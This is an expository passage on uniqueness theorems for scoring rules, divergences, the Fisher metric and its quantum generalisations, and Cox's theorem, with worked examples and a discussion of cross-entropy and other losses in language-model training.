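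For more than two outcomes, the case for the logarithm depends on locality. Locality is attractive if the aim is to judge forecasters by what happened. On a dry day, it is hard to see why a forecaster should lose points for having thought rain more likely than snow. But without locality, the Brier score and many other usable rules also qualify, so locality is a substantive assumption.

Forecasts can instead be judged by how useful they are for decisions. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2011), in *Proper local scoring rules*, note that almost any decision problem generates a proper score: let the forecast choose the action, then score the forecast by how well the action turns out. Suppose a council grits its roads whenever the forecast probability of ice exceeds a threshold t. Its loss is t if it grits needlessly and 1 − t if it fails to grit when there is ice. Averaged equally over all thresholds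 between 0 and 1, the loss is (1 − q)²/2, where q is the probability the forecast gave to what happened. This is a rescaled Brier score. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) describes all proper scores for yes/no questions as weightings of thresholds. The logarithmic score has weights proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)), which are largest near 0 and 1, so it suits someone whose decisions depend on small probabilities, such as the chance of a dam failing.

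### Two classes of divergence

A forecaster who reports q when the true distribution is p loses, on average, the gap at p between G and the plane touching it at q:

D(p, q) = G(p) − G(q) − ∇G(q)·(p − q).

This is the Bregman divergence of G, which is the KL divergence for the logarithmic score and Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)² for the Brier score. The f-divergences, Σ qᵢ f(pᵢ/qᵢ) with f convex and f(1) = 0, instead compare distributions through the ratios pᵢ/qᵢ. Processing the data, for example by merging outcomes, never increases an f-divergence.

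Csiszár's axioms for inference led to KL divergence because it alone, up to a constant factor, belongs to both classes. One can see this by comparing nearby distributions. If f is smooth and p and q are close together, the f-divergence is approximately

½ f″(1) Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²/pᵢ,

which is the Fisher metric up to a constant. A Bregman divergence depends only on the curvature of G, because adding a plane to G leaves every gap unchanged. So if the same divergence belongs to both classes, G must have the same curvature as f″(1) Σpᵢ ln pᵢ, and the divergence is a multiple of KL.

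This argument also works for two outcomes. Earlier proofs had covered only larger sets, but Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) proved the two-outcome case in *Information Measures*, without assuming that f is smooth. Closely related theorems can fail for two outcomes. For example, Pardo and Vajda had published a proof that any divergence must be an f-divergence if it is a sum over outcomes and never increases under processing. Jiao and colleagues found an apparently unnoticed error in this proof: it fails for two outcomes, where squared distance is a counterexample.

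With three outcomes, squared distance can increase under processing. Let p = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and q = (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). The last two outcomes are each half as likely under p as under q, so learning which of them happened gives no evidence about whether p or q is correct. Merging them therefore loses no such evidence, and the KL divergence stays at 0.382, but the squared distance rises from 0.24 to 0.32. Jiao and colleagues proved that with three or more outcomes, only multiples of KL among the Bregman divergences are unaffected by such lossless changes. With two outcomes, the only lossless change is to swap the labels, so every Bregman divergence that treats the two outcomes alike is also unaffected.

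### The case for the quadratic score

Reinhard Selten (1998) showed in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* that four properties determine the Brier score up to a positive linear transformation. The score must not depend on the order of the outcomes, must not change when an impossible outcome is added, and must be strictly proper. The fourth property, neutrality, requires the expected loss from reporting q when p is true to equal the expected loss from reporting p when q is true.

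Neutrality restricts G the most, because it makes the Bregman divergence symmetric. Symmetry means that the average slope of G between any two distributions equals the average of its slopes at the two ends. Only quadratic functions have this property, and the first two axioms then leave only multiples of Σpᵢ², apart from constants.

Whether neutrality is reasonable depends on which mistakes matter. Suppose a coin is fair and someone is certain that it will land heads. The first tails proves them wrong, and their KL divergence from the truth is infinite. If the coin always lands heads and someone gives heads a probability of one half, their forecast is only vague, and the divergence is ln 2. The Brier score treats the two mistakes alike. That seems wrong for a bookmaker, who could lose all their money by making the first mistake. But Selten wanted to compare theories by how well they predict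 experimental results, and a subject in an experiment may press the wrong button. A theory that gave that choice a probability of zero would get a logarithmic score of minus infinity, however well it predicted everything else.

Neither list of axioms looks tailored to its score, since someone could want locality or neutrality without having a formula in mind, yet the two lists lead to different scores. The spherical score, qᵢ/√(Σqⱼ²), is also strictly proper, and *A Characterization for the Spherical Scoring Rule* gives axioms for it.

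Philosophers who argue that beliefs should obey the laws of probability because this makes them more accurate often use the Brier score. Suppose someone's degree of belief is 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain. The total squared error is 0.34 if it rains and 0.74 if it doesn't. Beliefs of 0.6 and 0.4 do better either way, with errors of 0.32 and 0.72. The local logarithmic score can't support this argument, since anyone who believed every outcome with certainty would get a perfect score. A similar argument works if the score is extended to penalize belief in what did not happen.

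The choice of score still matters. If the error is the absolute difference instead of the square, both sets of beliefs have a total error of 0.8 if it rains and 1.2 if it doesn't, so the set that violates the laws of probability is no less accurate. Propriety rules out the absolute difference, but propriety is a condition about reporting probabilities, and someone who doubts that beliefs should be probabilities can fairly ask why they should accept it.

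### Scores that use derivatives

For a continuous quantity such as temperature, the forecast is a density q(x), and the logarithm is again essentially the only proper score that depends on q just through its value at the outcome. Parry and colleagues let the score also depend on derivatives of q at the outcome. Allowing only the first derivative adds no proper scores, but allowing the second adds a large family, which *Local proper scoring rules of order two* (2011) fully characterizes. Each higher even-order derivative adds more, and odd-order derivatives add none.

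The best-known member of the family comes from a method that Aapo Hyvärinen published in 2005. Written as a penalty, it is

q″(x)/q(x) − ½(q′(x)/q(x))².

If a normal forecast has the right mean but variance s², and the true variance is σ², the expected penalty is −1/s² + σ²/(2s⁴). This is smallest when s² = σ², as propriety requires.

Multiplying q by a constant doesn't change the penalty under Hyvärinen's score, so the score works for models that give only relative densities, where finding the constant that makes the total probability 1 would take an infeasible integral. The logarithmic score needs that constant. Hyvärinen's score also led to the score-based models that generate images. Its weakness is that it compares only neighbouring points. If a density has two widely separated peaks, changing their relative weights hardly affects q′/q near either peak, so the score is of little use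 for estimating the weights.

Dawid and colleagues extend the idea to discrete outcomes by letting a score depend on the probabilities of neighbouring outcomes. One example estimates how many fish live in a lake from repeated catches, without knowing how many were never caught. Their rule estimates the average number of catches per fish by dividing the number of catches of already tagged fish by the number of different fish caught. If 100 catches bring up 80 different fish, 20 of the catches were of tagged fish.

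They describe the numerator that way, but their formula counts every catch of a fish that was caught more than once, including the first. If 65 of the 80 fish were caught only once, the other 15 account for 35 catches. The estimate is then 35/80, or about 0.44 catches per fish, which implies about 229 fish in the lake.

### Training with cross-entropy

Developers usually train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) by minimizing the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. If tokens really follow the distribution p, its expected value is the cross-entropy:

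−Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ + Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The first term on the right is the entropy of p and the second is the KL divergence. For the weather forecaster who exaggerated, 1.003 = 0.898 + 0.105. *Beliefs Beyond Posteriors* (2026) gives the same decomposition averaged over contexts. Training can't change the entropy of the text, so minimizing cross-entropy means minimizing KL divergence.

The logarithmic score also has a measurable effect on the trained model. Suppose a model can make all its predictions more or less confident by raising its probabilities to a common power and rescaling them. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to this power is zero, which implies that the model's average entropy equals its cross-entropy. This holds even if the model is far from the true distribution. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) reports that the two quantities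 track each other in OLMo 2 models of several sizes, and that larger models have lower entropy because they have lower loss.

None of this explains why developers should prefer the logarithmic score. Every strictly proper score is optimized only by the true distribution, so with unlimited data and perfect optimization, a model that could represent any distribution would learn the true one under any of these scores.

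Real models are limited, so the choice of score affects which probabilities they learn. Suppose that when a couple eats out, neither orders dessert 70% of the time, one does 10% of the time and both do 20% of the time. A crude model assumes that each orders dessert independently with probability θ. Minimizing cross-entropy gives θ = 0.25, the correct share of desserts, while minimizing the Brier score gives θ ≈ 0.12. The first model gives the three cases probabilities of 0.56, 0.38 and 0.06, and the second gives 0.77, 0.21 and 0.015. The second model has a large relative error on the case where both order dessert, but smaller errors on the other two. Each model is better by the score used to fit it. This illustrates a finding by Merkle and Steyvers, cited in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025), that proper scores can rank the same models differently.

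Locality makes the logarithmic score practical for whole texts, because the score needs only the probability of the text that occurred. That probability is a product of next-token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. A Brier score for the whole text would need the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible texts, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. In base 2, the total loss is also approximately the length in bits of the text when compressed using the model.

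But a model that predicts one token at a time already computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) applies the Brier and spherical scores to each prediction separately. The sum of these scores is still strictly proper, because a model that gets every next-token distribution right also gets the distribution of whole texts right. The locality theorem explains why the logarithm is convenient for whole texts, but it doesn't rule out other losses for models trained token by token.

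The logarithmic score can be inconvenient for models that generate continuous vectors instead of tokens. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) uses a different strictly proper score because the likelihood is intractable. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) applies squared scoring to another kind of continuous language model.

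### Experiments with other losses

When Shao and colleagues trained translation and summarization models from scratch, those using the logarithmic score learned fastest and performed best, and those using the Brier score performed worst. They used training settings that earlier researchers had chosen for the logarithmic score, which may explain part of the gap. The ranking reversed when they fine-tuned models already trained with the logarithmic score. Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B with either alternative raised its BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, by more than 3 points on average. In a smaller translation model, the logarithmic score got much worse as BLEU improved, so better translations did not require better probabilities as measured by the logarithmic score.

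Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, went further and fine-tuned models with losses that depend only on the probability of the observed token, including −q, the linear score from the weather example. By the locality theorem, none of these alternatives to the logarithm is proper. Yet on mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 36.5% accuracy after fine-tuning with the linear score and 22.7% with the logarithm. The two did about equally well on medical reasoning, and the logarithm did better on puzzles unlike anything in the models' earlier training.

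The linear score puts little weight on tokens to which the model assigns low probability. This helps if the model has already learned the subject and many of those tokens are incidental wording, but hurts if the model still has most of the material to learn. The mathematics result isn't evidence against the logarithm as a way to elicit honest probabilities, because the test measured whether the answers were right.

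Forecasting is a better test because the probabilities are the model's intended output. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes/no questions about news events, each with a different strictly proper score as its reward, and tested them on 965 other questions. All five improved on the original model's mean squared error of 0.186. The logarithmic version reached 0.1653 and the Brier version 0.1648, and each did best on the score it was trained with. The gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies averaged 4.3 percentage points with the logarithmic reward, 5.7 with the Brier reward and 9.5 with a reward that concentrates on probabilities near one half.

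Most of these comparisons rest on a single training run. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the logarithmic and Brier runs with three random seeds, the small differences in overall performance varied with the seed, but the two rewards still produced different patterns of error. The questions had only two possible answers, so all five scores were local and the uniqueness theorem gave no reason to expect the logarithmic score to perform best.

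Some developers combine scores. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026) describes a model that makes quick decisions from a fixed set of options and is trained on a mixture of cross-entropy and the Brier score. The paper explains that the Brier score is included because its penalty for a rare, confident mistake is bounded.

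## Chentsov's theorem for the Fisher metric and its quantum counterpart

Between neighbouring distributions, the KL divergence and all other smooth f-divergences reduce to multiples of one expression, the Fisher metric. If the probabilities pᵢ change by tiny amounts uᵢ, which must add up to zero, the squared length of the change is

Σ uᵢ²/pᵢ.

In the Fisher metric, raising a coin's probability of heads from 50% to 50.1% has a length of 0.002. Raising it from 1% to 1.1% has a length of about 0.01, five times as much, and takes only about a twenty-fifth as many tosses to detect. More generally, a change of ε in the probability p of heads has squared length ε²/(p(1 − p)), while the share of heads in N tosses has variance p(1 − p)/N. The Cramér–Rao bound generalizes this connection. It states that no unbiased estimate of a parameter from N observations can have a variance below 1/(NI), where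 I is the squared Fisher length per unit change in the parameter. So an operational result supports the Fisher metric, as well as a uniqueness theorem.

The formula looks less arbitrary in the coordinates xᵢ = √pᵢ. The squares of the xᵢ sum to 1, so each distribution is a point on a sphere of radius 1. A small change uᵢ in pᵢ moves xᵢ by uᵢ/(2√pᵢ), and the squares of these movements sum to ¼ Σuᵢ²/pᵢ. The Fisher length is therefore twice the ordinary length on the sphere, and the distance between two distributions p and q is 2 arccos Σ√(pᵢqᵢ). For a coin, the distributions form a quarter circle, with certain heads at one end, certain tails at the other and the fair coin halfway between.

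### What Chentsov proved

The Fisher metric is a Riemannian metric, meaning that the squared length of a tiny change is a quadratic expression in the uᵢ. In 1972 the statistician Nikolai Chentsov asked which Riemannian metrics behave consistently when someone processes the data. A Markov map replaces each outcome i with an outcome j chosen with fixed probabilities that depend only on i. Markov maps include relabelling outcomes, merging them and adding random noise. Chentsov's theorem concerns a sequence of metrics, one for each number of outcomes. If no Markov map lengthens a change, every metric in the sequence is the Fisher metric multiplied by the same positive constant.

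The condition is easy to defend if length measures how well data can distinguish two hypotheses. Anyone who has the original data can do the processing themselves, so processing can't make the hypotheses easier to tell apart. *The uniqueness of the Fisher metric as information metric* (Lê, 2013) lists the condition as one of two natural requirements. The other is that lengths should stay the same when processing loses no relevant information.

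For example, suppose someone tosses a possibly biased coin, rolls a die after heads or draws a card after tails, and reports only the result of the roll or draw. The report shows how the coin landed but gives no further information about its bias. Splitting the outcomes in this way is a Markov map, and so is merging them again. Neither map may increase the length that the metric assigns to a change in the bias, so both must preserve it. Chentsov required only this invariance under splitting, as Fujiwara (2022) explains in *Hommage to Chentsov's theorem*.

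Squared distance fails the test because merging outcomes can increase it. It also matters that the condition covers random processing, such as splitting an outcome at random, because the Fisher metric multiplied by the number of outcomes never increases when outcomes merge and is ruled out only by splitting.

### The proof

When n outcomes are equally likely, relabelling them leaves the distribution unchanged, so the squared length must be symmetric in the uᵢ. Every symmetric quadratic form in the uᵢ is a linear combination of Σuᵢ² and (Σuᵢ)². The uᵢ sum to zero, so the squared length is cₙ Σuᵢ² for some constant cₙ.

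Splitting each outcome into k equally likely ones turns each uᵢ into k changes of uᵢ/k, which divides the sum of squares by k. The length must stay the same, so cₙₖ = k cₙ. Exchanging n and k gives cₙₖ = n cₖ, so cₙ/n is the same number C for every n. The squared length at the uniform distribution is therefore Cn Σuᵢ², which equals C Σuᵢ²/pᵢ because each pᵢ is 1/n.

For probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, split the outcomes into three, two and one equal parts, like the tickets in Shannon's proof. This produces six equally likely outcomes, where the squared length is

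6C(u₁²/3 + u₂²/2 + u₃²) = C(u₁²/(1/2) + u₂²/(1/3) + u₃²/(1/6)).

The same step works for all rational probabilities, and continuity covers the rest.

Without continuity, invariance under splitting allows other metrics, but they are pathological, so assuming continuity is again harmless. Let g be one of Hamel's discontinuous additive functions that is zero at every rational number. Then the metric Σuᵢ²/pᵢ + (Σ g(pᵢ)uᵢ/pᵢ)² is also invariant, because the values of g at the probabilities of a split outcome's parts add up to its value at the original probability.

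The full requirement that no processing lengthens a change makes it unnecessary to assume continuity. For any distribution p, one Markov map close to the identity takes a nearby rational distribution to p, and another takes p to a nearby rational distribution. The length of a change at p therefore lies between two Fisher lengths that can be made arbitrarily close.

### Assumptions that exclude useful alternatives

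Two other assumptions exclude measures that people use. The first is that the metric is Riemannian, so length must be the square root of a quadratic expression. This excludes Σ|uᵢ|, although Markov maps never increase it either. Σ|uᵢ| leads to the total variation distance, ½Σ|pᵢ − qᵢ|. If p and q are equally likely to be correct and someone sees a single outcome, their best chance of guessing which is correct is one half plus half this distance. The Fisher metric is more informative when p and q differ only slightly and there are many observations.

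The second assumption is that outcomes are only labels. If a forecaster moves some probability from 20°C to 21°C, most people would call that a smaller change than moving it to 40°C. No metric that is invariant under relabelling can reflect this difference, since relabelling can exchange 21°C and 40°C. The earth mover's distance does reflect it, because it measures how much probability has to move and how far, and it therefore violates Chentsov's condition. The condition is natural for telling hypotheses apart, but not for judging how wrong a forecast was.

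Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, uses the theorem to compare language models. The coordinates of a model's internal activations are arbitrary, because changing them and compensating in later layers leaves every output the same. The output probabilities, however, have the Fisher metric. Picozzi measured the distances between each model's next-token predictions in different contexts, then checked whether the pairs of contexts ranked similarly by distance across models. Across ten models, the average rank correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.62 for distances between activations in the middle layers. The theorem supports using the outputs for this purpose, but the metric ignores word meaning, so replacing "sofa" with "couch" counts the same as replacing it with "volcano".

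### Beyond finite probability distributions

Campbell (1986), in *An extended Čencov characterization of the information metric*, allowed positive numbers with any total, such as the number of animals of each species in a forest. As Montúfar, Rauh and Ay (2014) state the result in *On the Fisher Metric of Conditional Probability Polytopes*, the invariant metrics then have squared lengths of the form

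A(t)(Σuᵢ)² + C(t) t Σuᵢ²/pᵢ,

where t is the total. A and C can be any smooth functions that keep the result positive. Markov maps never change the total, so the axiom can't determine how lengths should depend on it. For probabilities, t is always 1 and Σuᵢ is zero, which leaves only the Fisher metric.

Montúfar and colleagues studied conditional probabilities, such as a robot's chances of choosing each action in each situation. All three of their approaches add together the Fisher metrics for each situation, but two weight the situations equally and the third weights them by how often they occur. They conclude that the right metric depends on the problem.

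In *Information geometry and sufficient statistics* (2012), Ay, Jost and colleagues extended Chentsov's uniqueness result to infinite sets of outcomes, for metrics that are invariant under all processing that preserves the relevant information. They assumed that lengths vary continuously within a family of distributions, and that the length of a change at a distribution doesn't depend on which family it comes from. Their proof approximates each change by step functions, which reduces the problem to Chentsov's finite case. Lê instead assumed that deterministic processing never lengthens a change. This required a stronger form of continuity, and Lê conjectured that other metrics would qualify without that stronger condition.

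Bauer, Bruveris and Michor (2014), in *Uniqueness of the Fisher-Rao metric on the space of smooth densities*, proved that the Fisher metric is unique up to a constant for smooth, positive probability densities on a closed space of at least two dimensions, such as the surface of a globe. They required only that smoothly relabelling the points leave lengths unchanged, with no condition on merging or splitting outcomes. This is enough because relabelling can stretch any smooth, positive density on such a space into any other. On a finite set, relabelling can only permute the probabilities, so the same requirement constrains the metric very little.

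On a circle, the same condition allows infinitely many metrics. The probability between two points acts as a distance along the circle, so a metric can also depend on how quickly the relative change in density varies with this distance. In two dimensions, a density gives areas but no distances, and smooth relabellings can shear the surface while preserving every area. Fewer relabellings preserve a density on the circle, so the condition excludes fewer metrics there.

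### Quantum states

A density matrix describes a quantum state and is diagonal in a suitable basis, with probabilities pᵢ as its diagonal entries. The counterparts of Markov maps are quantum channels, which represent all the physical processes a system can undergo, including noise and interaction with other systems. The quantum version of Chentsov's condition requires that no channel increase the length the metric assigns to a change of state.

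Morozova and Chentsov began the search for metrics that satisfy this condition, but, as *Extending the Fisher metric to density matrices* recounts, their result was incomplete. Dénes Petz solved the problem in 1996. If a small change has entries uᵢⱼ in the basis where the state is diagonal, the possible squared lengths, up to a constant, are

Σ |uᵢⱼ|²/m(pᵢ, pⱼ), with m(a, b) = b f(a/b).

Here f is a positive function with f(1) = 1 and f(x) = x f(1/x), which makes m a kind of average of a and b. The function f must also be operator monotone, meaning that if B − A has no negative eigenvalues, neither does f(B) − f(A). This is stricter than being increasing, since √x and x² both increase for positive x but only √x is operator monotone. Infinitely many functions qualify, and each gives a different metric. *Characterization of symmetric monotone metrics on the state space of quantum systems* gives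 an explicit formula for all of them.

All these metrics agree on the diagonal, because m(p, p) = p gives the Fisher metric there. They can differ only off the diagonal, where the change doesn't commute with the state (the product of the two matrices depends on their order). Chentsov's proof doesn't extend to such changes, because it relies on splitting outcomes to reach the uniform state, where symmetry determines a change's length. Every change commutes with the uniform quantum state, and lossless processing such as splitting can't make a noncommuting change commute.

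A qubit, such as the spin of an electron, shows how the metrics differ. One can picture its state as an arrow of length r, between 0 and 1. Measuring the spin along the arrow gives "up" with probability (1 + r)/2. Lengthening the arrow by a small amount ε changes only this probability, and every metric assigns that change the squared length ε²/(1 − r²). Turning the arrow so that its tip moves sideways by ε is an off-diagonal change. When r = 0.8, the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and the squared length of this sideways change is ε² multiplied by the following factor for each metric.

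| Metric | Average m(a, b) | Lengthening, r = 0.8 | Turning, r = 0.8 | Turning, as r approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bures | (a + b)/2 | 2.78 | 1 | 1 |
| Wigner–Yanase | ((√a + √b)/2)² | 2.78 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Kubo–Mori | (a − b)/(ln a − ln b) | 2.78 | 1.37 | infinite |
| Right logarithmic derivative | 2ab/(a + b) | 2.78 | 2.78 | infinite |

The Bures metric is the smallest in Petz's family and the right logarithmic derivative metric is the largest. At the uniform state, where the arrow has length zero, all four metrics give a factor of 1 in every direction.

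### Choosing a quantum metric

For probability distributions, the Fisher metric determines the best possible precision of an estimate, describes the geometry of the sphere formed by the square roots of the probabilities, and gives the curvature of the KL divergence. For quantum states, three different metrics fill these roles. The Bures metric determines the best precision for estimating a single parameter. The Wigner–Yanase metric comes from taking the square root of the density matrix, and is related to a measure of how far a state fails to commute with a conserved quantity such as energy. The Kubo–Mori metric is the curvature of the quantum version of KL divergence, and physicists use it in statistical mechanics.

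So the same axiom determines one formula for probabilities but allows an infinite family for quantum states. The classical theorem still holds, but it does not justify assuming that the Fisher metric's several roles all express a single concept of statistical distance, which must then have a single quantum version. The agreement between those roles depends on everything commuting.

Recent work mostly chooses the metric to fit the task. *Thermal Quantum Sensing* (2026) uses the Bures metric for estimation but finds that other monotone metrics appear in thermodynamic questions. *Optimal Linear-Rate Conversion of Unknown Mixed Qubit States via SWAP Tests* (2026) uses a complex-valued version of the right logarithmic derivative metric as its central quantity.

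Grasselli and Streater (2000), in *The Uniqueness of the Chentsov Metric*, restore uniqueness with an additional axiom. They start from two ways of combining quantum states, one that averages their density matrices and one that adds their logarithms. Each way defines its own rule for carrying a small change from one state to another. The axiom requires that the inner product of two changes stay the same when one rule carries the first and the other rule carries the second. Only multiples of the Kubo–Mori metric satisfy it. Grasselli and Streater adopt the axiom because they follow the statistician Shun-ichi Amari in treating this duality between the two rules as the fundamental structure, but an experimenter who wants the most precise estimate has no obvious need for it.

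*The Killing Form and Petz Uniqueness of Gaussian Bures Geometry* (2026) arrives at the Bures metric instead. For Gaussian states, which include ordinary thermal light, it requires the inverse of the quantum metric to equal the inverse of a classical Fisher metric plus a correction that is the same for every state. The paper first shows that the Bures metric splits in this way, then checks whether any other member of Petz's family does. The result is informative about the Bures metric, but the axiom looks tailored to that metric, which weakens the result as an argument for choosing it.

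Even the original axiom, monotonicity, is optional for some purposes. *Information geometry of nonmonotonic quantum natural gradient* (2025) studies metrics that violate it, for use in optimization. There the metric determines the direction and size of each step, so one that helps find the minimum quickly is useful whether or not it measures how distinguishable two states are.

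## Cox's theorem and the laws of probability

The uniqueness theorems for entropy, forecast scores and the Fisher metric all take probabilities as given. In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox asked why degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Frequencies obey them because they are proportions, but many beliefs concern events that can happen only once, such as the collapse of a particular bridge. As Van Horn explains in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference* (2003), Cox's theorem answers statisticians who see no reason to apply rules for frequencies to such beliefs. Cox later expanded the argument in *The Algebra of Probable Inference* (1961).

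Many writers treat Cox's theorem as conclusive, but whether it supports their claims depends on several conditions that their summaries tend to leave out. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) credits Cox with a proof that probability is the only consistent extension of logic to partial truths. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) relies on the theorem to argue that when courts compare rival explanations of the evidence, they can express the comparison in probabilities.

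### Two conditions on plausibility

Let b(A | C) be a real number that measures how plausible A is, given C. Cox's two main conditions are:

1. The plausibility of a statement determines the plausibility of its negation, so b(not A | C) = S(b(A | C)) for some function S.
2. Two conditional plausibilities determine the plausibility of a conjunction, so b(A and B | C) = F(b(A | B and C), b(B | C)) for some function F.

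For probabilities, S(x) = 1 − x and F(x, y) = xy.

The second condition uses the plausibility of A given B because the separate plausibilities of A and B don't determine the plausibility of "A and B". Heads and tails are equally plausible results of a coin toss, yet "heads and heads" is as plausible as heads alone, while "heads and tails" is impossible. Van Horn considers nine possible sets of inputs for F, eliminates five with examples like this, and chooses the simplest of the remaining four. He admits that there is no completely compelling reason for this choice, though he knows of nobody who has disputed it.

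Cox concluded only that plausibilities are isomorphic to probabilities, meaning that some continuous, one-to-one rescaling turns them into probabilities. For example, an event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p). For odds, the negation function is S(x) = 1/x and the conjunction function is F(x, y) = xy/(1 + x + y). With a fair coin, heads has odds of 1, and two heads in a row have odds of F(1, 1) = 1/3. Rescaling each odds value x to x/(1 + x) turns the two functions into the familiar 1 − p and pq. The theorem therefore allows any such scale and excludes only systems that no rescaling can turn into probability.

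### The associativity equation

Drawing a card, drawing a red card, drawing a heart, and drawing a face card that is a heart are four events, each contained in the one before. Let z be the plausibility that the card is red, y that a red card is a heart, and x that a heart is a face card.

The plausibility of drawing a heart is F(y, z), so the plausibility of drawing a face card of hearts is F(x, F(y, z)). One can also first work out how plausible it is that a red card is a face card of hearts, which is F(x, y), and combine that with z. Both routes lead to the plausibility of the same event, so

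F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z).

This is the associativity equation. János Aczél proved that if F satisfies it for all values, and is continuous and strictly increasing in both arguments, then there is an increasing function w for which

w(F(x, y)) = w(x) w(y).

In other words, F is ordinary multiplication on a different scale. To see why, let a be a value between impossibility and certainty. Define the "square" of a as F(a, a), its "cube" as F(a, F(a, a)), and so on. Because F is associative, grouping doesn't matter, so combining the mth power with the nth gives the (m + n)th. Continuity ensures that a also has a square root, a value r with F(r, r) = a, and strict increase ensures that it has only one. The same is true of other roots. Now let w be 1/2 at a, 1/4 at its square, 1/√2 at its square root, and so on. On all these values F corresponds to ordinary multiplication, and since w has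 to be increasing, there is only one way to fill in the values between them.

The rescaling still has a free exponent, because the square of w also turns F into multiplication. Van Horn chooses the exponent that gives a rescaled plausibility of 1/2 to any statement exactly as plausible as its negation. It remains to find S on the new scale. Negating a statement twice restores it, so S(S(x)) = x. A second equation comes from calculating the plausibility of rain without wind in two ways. Let y be the plausibility of rain and x that of rain with wind. Given rain, wind has plausibility x/y, so rain without wind has plausibility y S(x/y). Alternatively, start from "not both rain and wind", which has plausibility S(x). Given that, no rain has plausibility S(y)/S(x), and rain has whatever S assigns to its negation. Therefore

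y S(x/y) = S(x) S(S(y)/S(x)).

Jeff Paris showed in 1994 that if these equations hold for all values, the only suitable decreasing function is S(x) = 1 − x. With the product rule for F, this gives the usual laws of probability.

### Halpern's counterexample

The card argument establishes associativity only for numbers x, y and z that are the plausibilities along some chain of nested events, but the proof that F is multiplication up to a change of scale needs associativity for all numbers. With finitely many events, only finitely many such triples occur, and *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (Halpern, 1999) gives a counterexample to Cox's theorem in this finite case.

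His example has twelve outcomes in four groups of three. Each group is thousands of times more likely than the one before, which keeps the groups from interfering with each other. Within a group, only the relative weights matter.

| Relative weights of outcomes 1, 2, 3 | Outcome 1, given 1 or 2 | 1 or 2, given the group | Outcome 1, given the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
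| 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

In every row, F has to combine the second and third columns into the fourth. The first three rows follow the ordinary product rule, but in the last row Halpern lowered the result slightly. When F combines 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19, starting with the first two gives F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19, while starting with the last two gives F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19. So F is not associative, and no rescaling can turn these plausibilities into probabilities. Cox's two conditions allow this because no chain of nested events in the example has the plausibilities 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 in succession.

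Stronger smoothness conditions don't help. Halpern proved that F can be infinitely differentiable and strictly increasing for positive values, with S(x) = 1 − x. The plausibilities of mutually exclusive events also add, as probabilities do.

All the plausibilities are within δ of an ordinary probability, and δ can be as small as one likes. Halpern conjectured that everything satisfying Cox's conditions is close, in some sense, to a probability. If so, the counterexample resembles Hamel's wild functions: it refutes the theorem as stated but is not a system anyone might want to use. But Halpern found the same gap in proofs by Hans Reichenbach and Terrence Fine, and suspected it in Aczél's version of Cox's theorem. Jean-Claude Falmagne had found a similar mistake in a utility model of choice in 1981, and knew of at least two more in psychology. Any uniqueness proof that relies on a functional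 equation is open to this mistake if its axioms concern only the values that actually occur.

### Minimum instead of multiplication

In 1990, Didier Dubois and Henri Prade published an example that is more troubling for the theorem, because people might want to reason in a similar way. They kept S(x) = 1 − x but made a conjunction as plausible as its less plausible input, so F(x, y) = min(x, y).

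A simple system of this kind has three levels. Suppose a detective rates every claim as proved (1), disproved (0) or open (½). If it is open whether the butler was in the house, and open whether he is guilty given that he was, then it is open whether he was there and is guilty. The negation of an open claim is also open. Both of Cox's conditions hold, and the function that combines the two ratings, the minimum, is associative for all values. But no rescaling can turn the ratings into probabilities. If "open" became the probability q, the product rule would require q × q = q, so q would have to be 0 or 1, which already stand for disproved and proved.

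Cox excluded the minimum by requiring F to be twice differentiable, and later authors excluded it by requiring F to be strictly increasing. Van Horn concedes that his proof needs the latter requirement. He argues that if B becomes more plausible, and A given B becomes no less plausible, then "A and B" should become more plausible too. He reports that many people share this intuition but some don't. The detective doesn't, because the detective keeps the plausibility of an open claim fixed until evidence settles it.

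So a condition that looks technical excludes a usable way of thinking, just as additivity excluded percentage growth. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* lists three assumptions behind Cox's theorem: degrees of belief are real numbers, they agree with classical logic when everything is certain, and equivalent lines of reasoning lead to the same result. The detective satisfies all three, so consistency in this sense does not uniquely determine probability.

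### The exchange with Snow

Halpern first presented the counterexample at a conference in 1996. In *On the Correctness and Reasonableness of Cox's Theorem for Finite Domains*, Snow (1998) replied that Cox had explicitly assumed the associativity equation for all values, so the counterexample did not refute the theorem Cox had proved. Halpern accepted this in *Cox's Theorem Revisited* and called his mistake a "glaring inaccuracy".

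But he thought the correction, if anything, "makes matters worse". If F is associative for all values and has continuous second derivatives, then it is equivalent to multiplication after a change of scale, whether or not it has anything to do with belief. That step doesn't use Cox's second condition. So anyone who assumes that such an F governs conjunctions has already assumed a large part of the conclusion.

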